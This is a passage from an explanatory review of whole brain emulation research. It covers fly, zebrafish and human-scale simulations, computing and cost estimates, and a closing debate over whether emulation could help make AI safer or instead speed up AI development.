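Most of the model's neurons are silent at any moment because, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, they have no baseline activity and fire only when a signal reaches them. Schons instead writes that most of the virtual brain "was silenced" to keep it from interfering with feeding, which suggests that someone switched it off. Real neurons often fire spontaneously. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so the model can miss circuits that work by suppressing ongoing activity. The model also leaves out learning,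 direct electrical connections between neurons, and most neuromodulation. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with realistic spontaneous activity.

### The zebrafish dataset and ZAPBench

Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google Research are producing an aligned dataset from a single larval zebrafish. They recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons about once a second for two hours. During the recording, they held the fish's head in place and showed it moving stripes, flashes and other patterns. When the fish tried to swim, signals from its motor nerves controlled how the scene moved. The team then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons puts the cost at more than $10 million since 2019 and expected the connectome to be finished in 2026.

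Lueckmann and colleagues have already used the activity recordings to build ZAPBench, a benchmark released in 2025. A model is given 10 seconds of activity, predicts the next 30 seconds, and is scored on its average error per neuron. The recording covers nine types of visual task, and the team kept one entirely out of training to test how well models predict activity in a new situation.

Immer and colleagues (2025) tried predicting the raw video of the brain rather than separate traces for each neuron. This helped when the model was given only a short stretch of past activity, but made little difference with a longer one. Training the model first on data from two other fish didn't improve its predictions. The test was small, but it raises doubts about how easily models can transfer from one animal to another.

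ZAPBench scores models on how accurately they predict activity, whether or not they work like a brain, and its recording, at one frame per second, is too slow to test the timing of spikes. Once the connectome is ready, researchers can check whether knowing the fish's wiring improves the predictions. If it does, that would be direct evidence that structure helps reveal function.

### A model with as many neurons as a human brain

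The largest brain model comes from Fudan University in Shanghai, where Lu and colleagues (2024) simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, depending on how often the neurons fired. Schons reports that simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours.

No human connectome exists, so the team estimated the wiring from MRI scans of Jianfeng Feng, the mathematician who leads the project. The scans divided the brain into cubes 3 mm wide. At the brain's average density, each cube holds about two million neurons, and the scans do not show which of them connect. The model has about 550 synapses per neuron, which Schons considers five to ten times too few.

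Lu and colleagues tuned the model to match fMRI scans of Feng's brain, which measure blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The match was close, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. Since the model's connections between individual neurons were guesses, the result mainly shows that an fMRI match can establish little about a model's wiring.

### How much computing a brain model needs

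Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a mouse model, together with its synapses, needs 15–30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3–4 million operations per second. These ranges run from point neurons to neurons with five compartments. A model with 70 million neurons would need about 1–2 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, among the largest GPUs when they wrote, holds 288 gigabytes, so it would take four to eight of them just to fit the model in memory.

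The table uses the same figures per neuron for the other species, which gives only a rough guide because the number of synapses per neuron varies.

| Organism | Memory | Operations per second | GPUs needed for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 5–9 megabytes | 0.1–1.2 billion | 1 |
| Fruit fly | 2–4 gigabytes | 0.04–0.6 trillion | 1 |
| Mouse | 1–2 terabytes | 0.02–0.3 quadrillion | 4–8 |
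| Human | 1.3–2.6 petabytes | 0.03–0.3 quintillion | 4,500–9,000 |

The project's own texts give different estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (0.1 quadrillion operations per second), in line with the table. In his essay, Schons gives 5–10 petaFLOP/s, which is 50 to 100 times more. That figure is inconsistent with his own estimate of 1–10 million operations per neuron, which would come to 0.07–0.7 petaFLOP/s.

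Neither text explains the gap, but the two totals may be based on different ways of running the model. A time-based program updates every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second, whether or not anything has happened. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which in the rodent cortex happens about four times a second on average. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the event-driven approach cuts total computing by a factor of a hundred or more, which is about the size of the gap.

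Schons estimates that a human brain model would need 1–3 petabytes of memory, about 10 exaFLOP/s (10 quintillion operations per second) and 20,000 GPUs. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, already has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. Moving the data is the harder problem. A time-based model of a mouse brain would need to move 10–20 petabytes a second to run in real time if it had to read all its memory at every step.

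The GPUs also have to exchange data about which neurons have fired, and they can sit idle while they wait. Schons attributes the Fudan model's slow speed mainly to this delay. The problem has grown because processors have improved faster than the links between them. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, these rates compound to increases of about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold.

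Event-driven programs reduce the traffic, but they save less in dense networks where many neurons fire at once. Modeling neurons in more detail could raise all these figures, and some researchers think a faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

### Starting with small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to start with worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies. They would collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual animals, then build models and find out which biological details affect accuracy. If electrical connections between neurons had little effect, for example, later projects could save money by not mapping them. Success would also help justify the much larger sums needed for mammals.

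For mammals, software would have to learn to infer how neurons behave from brain tissue alone. Schons compares this to speech recognition, which learns to turn sound into text from many paired examples. The brain software would learn from samples of tissue paired with recordings of their activity.

The best direct evidence comes from Holler and colleagues (2021), who measured the strength of connections between neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger. Modellers can therefore estimate connection strength from images alone, but only in one area of the cortex so far. Synapse size doesn't reveal a neuron's firing threshold, its mix of ion channels or its response to neuromodulators.

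A fruit fly study gives further grounds for optimism. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, using real wiring but no recordings of activity. They adjusted the remaining parameters until the model could detect motion in film clips. Its neurons then showed known properties of the fly's motion-detecting cells, such as a preference for certain directions. However, the method depends on knowing what a circuit is for, which is much harder to say for most of a mammal's brain.

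Moving from small animals to mammals may be the weakest step. Schons acknowledges that the method might not generalise across individuals, brain regions or species, and that it "might fail entirely". He suggests also training it on mouse tissue, using two cubic-millimetre samples from each animal, one from a fixed set of regions and the other from anywhere else in the brain. Researchers would record activity in each sample at 200 Hz or more for about ten hours before mapping it.

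Current methods fall far short of this. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, but Bai and colleagues (2024) used voltage imaging to record just over 300 at a suitable speed, for a little over 20 minutes. Many of the samples would also be too deep for microscopes to reach.

The cost is equally uncertain. Schons hopes to reduce it to $0.5–$5 million per cubic-millimetre sample, but doesn't know whether the software would need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 hours of recordings. At ten hours per sample, the total would be between $5 million and $5 billion. The upper figure is five times his budget for an entire mouse emulation.

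Researchers probably can't record the complete activity of a human brain, so they couldn't check a whole emulation of one neuron by neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues also say that behaviour alone can't confirm that a model works like the brain. Confidence in a human emulation would have to rest largely on the method having worked in other animals.

### Schons's costs and dates

Schons's essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives his own forecasts for three stages, based on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses from technological trends. He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and they depend on first succeeding with a small brain.

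| Emulation | Cost | Date | With his error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal with under a million neurons | About $100 million | 3–8 years (2029–2034) | None given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | $10 billion; 2040s |
| Human | Tens of billions | Late 2040s | Hundreds of billions; late 2060s to late 2090s |

The first $100 million would pay for aligned datasets with molecular labels from several adult insects or young fish, and for research on plasticity and neuromodulation. Schons thinks a zebrafish is the most likely first success. This is the most credible of his forecasts because fly and fish researchers have already shown that most of the separate steps are possible. But the field has no agreed test for a "well-validated and accurate" emulation, so people could easily disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

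His budget of tens of billions of dollars for a human emulation looks low even by his own figures. Elsewhere in the essay, he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current microscope and storage prices, even with proofreading almost fully automated. Those prices would also have to fall a long way to meet his budget.

Readers can try different assumptions in the Brain Emulation Guesstimator, an interactive game that accompanies the essay. The project has also published a more detailed budget template for mouse connectomes, which assumes five years of work, $50 million of microscopes, 1,000 GPUs and staff who cost $150,000 a year each.

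Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many individuals. A generic human emulation would not have any particular person's memories, so it couldn't answer the question about the diarist's childhood. His projected dates don't cover copying an individual, which would be a further and more speculative step.

He also doubts that AI will greatly shorten these timelines. Building an emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of them physical. Tissue takes time to stain and expand, equipment is expensive, and much of the skill comes from years of laboratory practice. If AI made half of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the project would still take half as long. New discoveries could also add work, for instance if modellers need hundreds of molecular labels rather than a few.

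The argument is strongest for steps with a fixed duration, such as waiting for an animal to grow or recording its behaviour for hours. It is weaker for steps that AI could help replace. PATHFINDER has already removed much of the human work from proofreading, and a brighter voltage sensor designed with AI could make some recordings possible for the first time.

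## Whether brain emulation could make AI safer

The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 says very little about AI risk. One sentence in its introduction mentions the hope that brain-like AI would be easier to align with human values. The executive summary doesn't mention AI safety, and presents emulations as tools for studying cognition, disease and perhaps consciousness.

Yet Schons first became interested in the subject because of AI risk. He thought AI models might act more in line with human values if their thought and behaviour came directly from human brains. He writes that he is now "less certain" of this because AI is developing so fast, but he has become more confident in emulation itself, which he considered absurd in 2023. He now stresses other benefits, such as learning how brains solve computing problems and running some mental health experiments on a computer first.

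Sandberg praised the numbers in Zanichelli and colleagues' report. The argument about AI took place mainly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The project also announced the final version of the report on LessWrong.

### The case for emulation as a safety tool

The idea is older than the report. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon considered whether emulation could help people build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. She did not expect a world of emulations to be a stable end state.

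Engineers don't know how to specify human values or reliably train an AI to hold them, but a faithful emulation of a decent person would already have that person's values. People could copy it, run the copies faster than a biological brain, and have them check the work of AI systems or do safety research. A more ambitious plan is for the emulation to make itself more intelligent in careful steps until it can protect humanity from other AI. Researchers could also take the more modest approach of studying an emulation as a working example of human values.

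A comment on *Digital people could make AI safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the neuroscience needed for emulation could produce fast brain–computer interfaces before emulation itself, which might also help with alignment.

But human values don't guarantee good behaviour. People often treat those with less power badly, and an enhanced emulation could have far more power than anyone else. An emulation might also have moral claims of its own. A reader asked on Asimov Press, which published Schons's essay, whether a sufficiently faithful emulation would deserve the same protections as a biological human. The reply was that researchers will indeed have to face this question once emulations are sophisticated enough. The question is especially awkward for a plan that involves copying a person many times and putting the copies to work.

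### Whether emulations would arrive in time

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the LessWrong essay that calls the report's analysis a frozen-weights approximation, makes the most detailed case against the hope that brain emulation could make AI safer. Its author posts as djbinder and works at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The username, the employer and a series of posts on industrial growth indicate that this is Damon Binder, who wrote *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder relies mainly on the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, calling it by far the best source for detailed reading. Binder also used the AI model Claude extensively for the calculations and writing.

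Binder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. Emulation would therefore have to come after AGI, and the question is how long after. Even if AI took over all the analysis and planning, Binder estimates that three physical stages would remain:

| Stage | Time | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
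| Testing the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt adds weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Tissue preparation alone takes several weeks |

Binder estimates a total of about six months if almost everything goes right, and realistically more than a year. The shortest times in the table add up to seven months, so the six-month estimate requires some stages to overlap.

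The first stage is the least certain. An emulation that can learn needs rules for how each kind of synapse changes over hours and days, and researchers can't yet observe these changes across an intact brain. Binder suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and then destroying them to read their molecular state. One million measurements of this kind would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–$10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be needed.

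Small errors in these rules could greatly change how an emulation behaves. Antidepressants, sleep loss and even single genetic differences alter mood, memory or thinking, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules might behave like someone on a long course of drugs. Binder thinks that uploading a person could easily produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". The scan would also destroy the original brain, which limits how many people would volunteer.

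Scanning a human brain in one year would take an estimated 16,000 microscopes, at a cost of roughly $4 billion. This is optimistic because it assumes that engineers can combine the speed of one existing microscope with the resolution of another, which nobody has done. But a superintelligent AI might invent a much better scanning method. Binder doubts it, because any method has to extract petabytes of detail from deep inside the tissue, but admits to not having looked very hard at the alternatives.

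### What an hour of emulated thought would cost

Binder estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000–40,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The central estimate of 20,000 matches Schons's estimate. At $2 per GPU per hour, running an emulation on 20,000 GPUs would cost $40,000 an hour.

The emulation might run up to five times faster than a biological brain, which would lower the price to $8,000 per hour of human-equivalent work. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much, depending on its speed. The same GPUs could run 1,250–2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Binder calculates that 1 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations.

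These figures depend heavily on memory, because the GPUs have to hold the state of about 170 trillion synapses. The central estimate assumes that programmers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves. No one has tested this in a detailed brain simulation, and if those synapses had to be kept, the cost would double to about $80,000 an hour. Newer GPUs have more memory, so fewer are needed. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes and a Blackwell Ultra holds 288, so about 7,000 Blackwell Ultras could store the 2 petabytes in the central estimate.

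Engineers might also train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. Binder thinks this could work for a few seconds of behaviour but doubts it would capture how someone's beliefs develop over months. Producing the training data could mean running an emulated person through years of experience, which raises the moral problem again.

Cost alone doesn't rule out the safety plan. A government might pay $40,000 an hour for a few completely trustworthy overseers, even if it would never pay that for ordinary office work. Binder replies that emulations may not deserve such trust, because researchers have much more practice at inspecting and testing language models, and even a perfect copy of a good person might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. But an emulation is also a program, and every simulated neuron would be open to view, which weakens the point about inspection.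 The worry about strange circumstances is harder to answer because no human has ever lived as software.

Binder sees cheaper alternatives to the modest plan of studying an emulation's values. Researchers can interview living people, and language models have already learned a lot about human morality from human writing.

### What $100 million would buy

Since emulations would arrive late and cost so much, Binder thinks they could matter only if governments paused AI development worldwide after AGI and the pause lasted long enough for someone to build one. Funding brain emulation now would help if it made the emulation ready just before a pause collapsed instead of just after.

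Suppose the pause has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month, and an emulation takes *T* months to build. The chance that the pause survives that long is e^(−hT). If earlier spending saves Δ months, the chance that those months make the difference is approximately:

V ≈ h · Δ · e^(−hT)

A very stable pause makes *h* small, so the emulation arrives in time anyway. A very unstable one makes e^(−hT) small, so the emulation is too late anyway. The value peaks when h = 1/T, which means that the pause lasts on average exactly as long as the emulation takes to build. With a 12-month build and a saving of 0.3 months:

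V = Δ / (e · T) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

The pause is unlikely to have this ideal length, so Binder uses 0.3 percent. Most of the inputs to the full estimate are guesses:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by all emulation research before AGI | 1 month, if AGI is five years away | Guess |
| Share of that due to an extra $100 million | 30% | Assumes others spend $250 million |
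| Time to build an emulation after AGI | 12 months | Rough estimate from the laboratory steps |
| Chance that the time saved makes the difference | 0.3% | Judgement, below the 0.9% maximum |
| Chance that emulations are useful for safety | 10% | Guess |
| Chance that politics allows a pause, if they are | 10% | Guess |
| Cut in existential risk if they arrive in time | 10 percentage points | Guess, which Binder calls generous |

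Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Multiplying the last four values gives a reduction in this risk of about three in a million for $100 million. Binder concludes that the $100 million investment is probably not cost-effective but that a $10 million grant might be, because the first few million dollars gain the most time.

Tripling just three of the guesses would make the result 27 times larger. Even as it stands, if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, reducing its probability by three in a million would save 24,000 lives in expectation, at about $4,200 per life. That isn't obviously a bad use of money, so Binder's verdict depends on funders having much better ways to reduce existential risk.

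The estimate also leaves out any added risk from AGI arriving sooner. In an appendix, Binder calculates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days, assuming that neuroscience drives 3 percent of AI progress and that the money would add 7 percent to a year's relevant neuroscience spending. Binder calls a day negligible, but the estimated benefit is negligible too. If getting AGI a year sooner raised existential risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points, the harm from the 0.8-day speedup would outweigh the entire benefit of the $100 million. Many people who worry about AI would expect a year to raise the risk by more than that.

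### Why partial success could be harmful

Another 2026 post, on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, is mainly about that downside. Its author agrees that a true human emulation would be very valuable but argues that research aimed at building one is harmful by default.

The argument is that researchers will be able to emulate parts of a human brain, or some of what it does, long before they can emulate a whole one. These partial brain emulations include anything that captures part of what makes human brains powerful, such as a model of a single neuron that stays accurate for a long time, as well as the tools for making such models. AI developers could copy these results, enlarge them and train them for other purposes. Since they only need the results to be useful, they could benefit from work that is nowhere near a safe emulation of a human. A project that stopped anywhere between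 5 and 95 percent of the way would therefore have sped up AI without producing the emulation that was supposed to make it safe.

The author argues that emulating only the fast electrical signals, without the rules for learning, wouldn't solve this problem, because the model would be accurate for only seconds or minutes and no more useful than existing language models. A secret project wouldn't solve it either, because the work is too large and would take too many years to stay secret.

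The post's example of a likely user is Flourish, a company that raised $500 million in 2026. One of its neuroscientists wants to collect brain data at several scales to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Flourish shows there is demand for such results, but it also weakens the argument a little, because an emulation project adds less danger if a well-funded company is already looking for the algorithm. The author accepts that the case for a race to emulation would be stronger if such a company had already found the dangerous parts, but thinks that until then a project that produces insights could still make things worse.

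Binder's one-day estimate relies on the fact that few recent AI advances came from neuroscience. The post's author doesn't dispute this, but says it is because neuroscience hasn't yet learned enough for AI developers to take much from it. That would have changed by the time a project came close to emulating a human brain. Past rates can't settle this disagreement, since nobody has yet come close. Binder does consider a 20 percent chance per decade of a breakthrough that speeds AI up by five years, which raises neuroscience's share of AI progress to 10 percent. Even the highest estimate in the appendix is about four days.

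A commenter objected that AI companies are advancing quickly without help from brain research, so leaks from emulation projects to those companies hardly matter. The commenter argued that the companies will build superintelligent AI anyway unless all AI research is banned, and that under such a ban, funding emulation would be the safest next step. The author answered that conceptual research is hard to police, and that emulation work, as a hidden form of it, would gradually weaken any ban. The plan to use emulations for safety also assumes that human brains can do something important that AI can't. If so, an emulation project would be the first to put that ability into a computer, where others could take it.

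### How the argument applies to the report

The post accurately criticises the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025. The report's plan is to infer neurons' behaviour from their structure, but the main example behind that plan, the study by Holler and colleagues, recovered only the strength of synapses. The study doesn't help with the slower changes in genes, cell shape and connections that learning depends on, and the report's minimal brain emulation doesn't require plasticity at all.

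The author also suspects that researchers will fill such gaps with machine learning. The preprint suggests that "black-box" models, which assume little about biology, might in theory work for small animals with similar brains. Lappalainen and colleagues set the unknown values in their fly model by training it to detect motion. This is reasonable for a fly, but using the same method for a human model would weaken the claim that the result is human, because training rewards any mechanism that works, and many mechanisms that people don't have could work. The finished model might act like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually become less human as it learned differently from a person.

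This worry reads more into the report than it contains, as its author acknowledges it may. The report's remark about black-box models concerns small animals, and it favors models based on biology for mammals. The worry is still reasonable, because the report offers no complete substitute for the missing learning rules.

The work that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend first, on worms, flies and zebrafish larvae, also poses a less immediate danger. These animals have no cerebral cortex, the part of the mammalian brain that most interests people looking for a general learning algorithm. One commenter proposed emulating flies, then mice, then small primates, and testing each emulation against the real animal. The commenter argued that this makes progress easier to check than in other safety research. The author's concern begins with the mouse, because someone else could enlarge and train its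 emulated cortex.

Commenters also discussed how long an emulation would have to stay human to be useful. One proposal was to run many short-lived copies that pass work to each other. The author was sceptical of copies that last two minutes or even half an hour, found five to ten hours somewhat plausible, and guessed that a month would probably be enough. A frozen emulation would not stay human for nearly long enough.

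### Connectomics as a possible exception

The post accepts that mapping brain wiring (connectomics) might be safer than other emulation research, and cites a 2023 essay in favour of it by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. A commenter developed this defence at length but agreed that projects aimed at a complete human emulation are probably harmful.

The defence separates the cortex from the neurons behind innate human drives. The commenter thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm. Finding it would help people build more powerful AI, but a wiring map of the whole brain would add little, because scientists have already studied small pieces of cortex in great detail. A map also records the brain at a single moment, so it doesn't show how the cortex learns. Innate drives, such as compassion and the pain of loneliness, come from a few thousand distinct groups of neurons,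 many of them in deep structures such as the hypothalamus. Scientists characterise about ten of these groups a year, so at that rate they would need centuries to cover them all. A wiring map could show them which groups to study first.

Understanding these drives could help people design an AI that cares about others. AI developers can build a capable system without that knowledge, so the research might improve safety without making AI much more powerful. The commenter imagines a basic human connectome by 2040 or 2050, which would help only if AGI came late or people still needed the data after AGI arrived.

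Another commenter doubted that brain imaging could reach such deep circuits. Depth is a serious problem for recording activity but not for mapping wiring, since researchers can slice dead tissue at any depth. A larger difficulty is that the hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides, and the worm experiments by Randi and colleagues showed how much a wiring map can miss when neurons signal outside synapses. Maps with molecular labels would help, but researchers would still have to work out which circuits produce compassion, and the commenter concedes that a connectome won't reveal this by itself.

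The post's author remained unconvinced. A project to emulate the brain would map the cortex as well, and publishing the map would make partial emulations easier to build. The author also thinks that funders have a poor record of telling helpful research from research that mostly speeds up AI, so they should be wary even of a good argument for an exception. The author and the commenter disagree because they favor different strategies. The author wants to delay AGI for as long as possible and thinks alignment research is unlikely to succeed in the meantime. The commenter doubts that anyone can delay AGI indefinitely, and would accept a small risk of speeding it up to better understand human motives.
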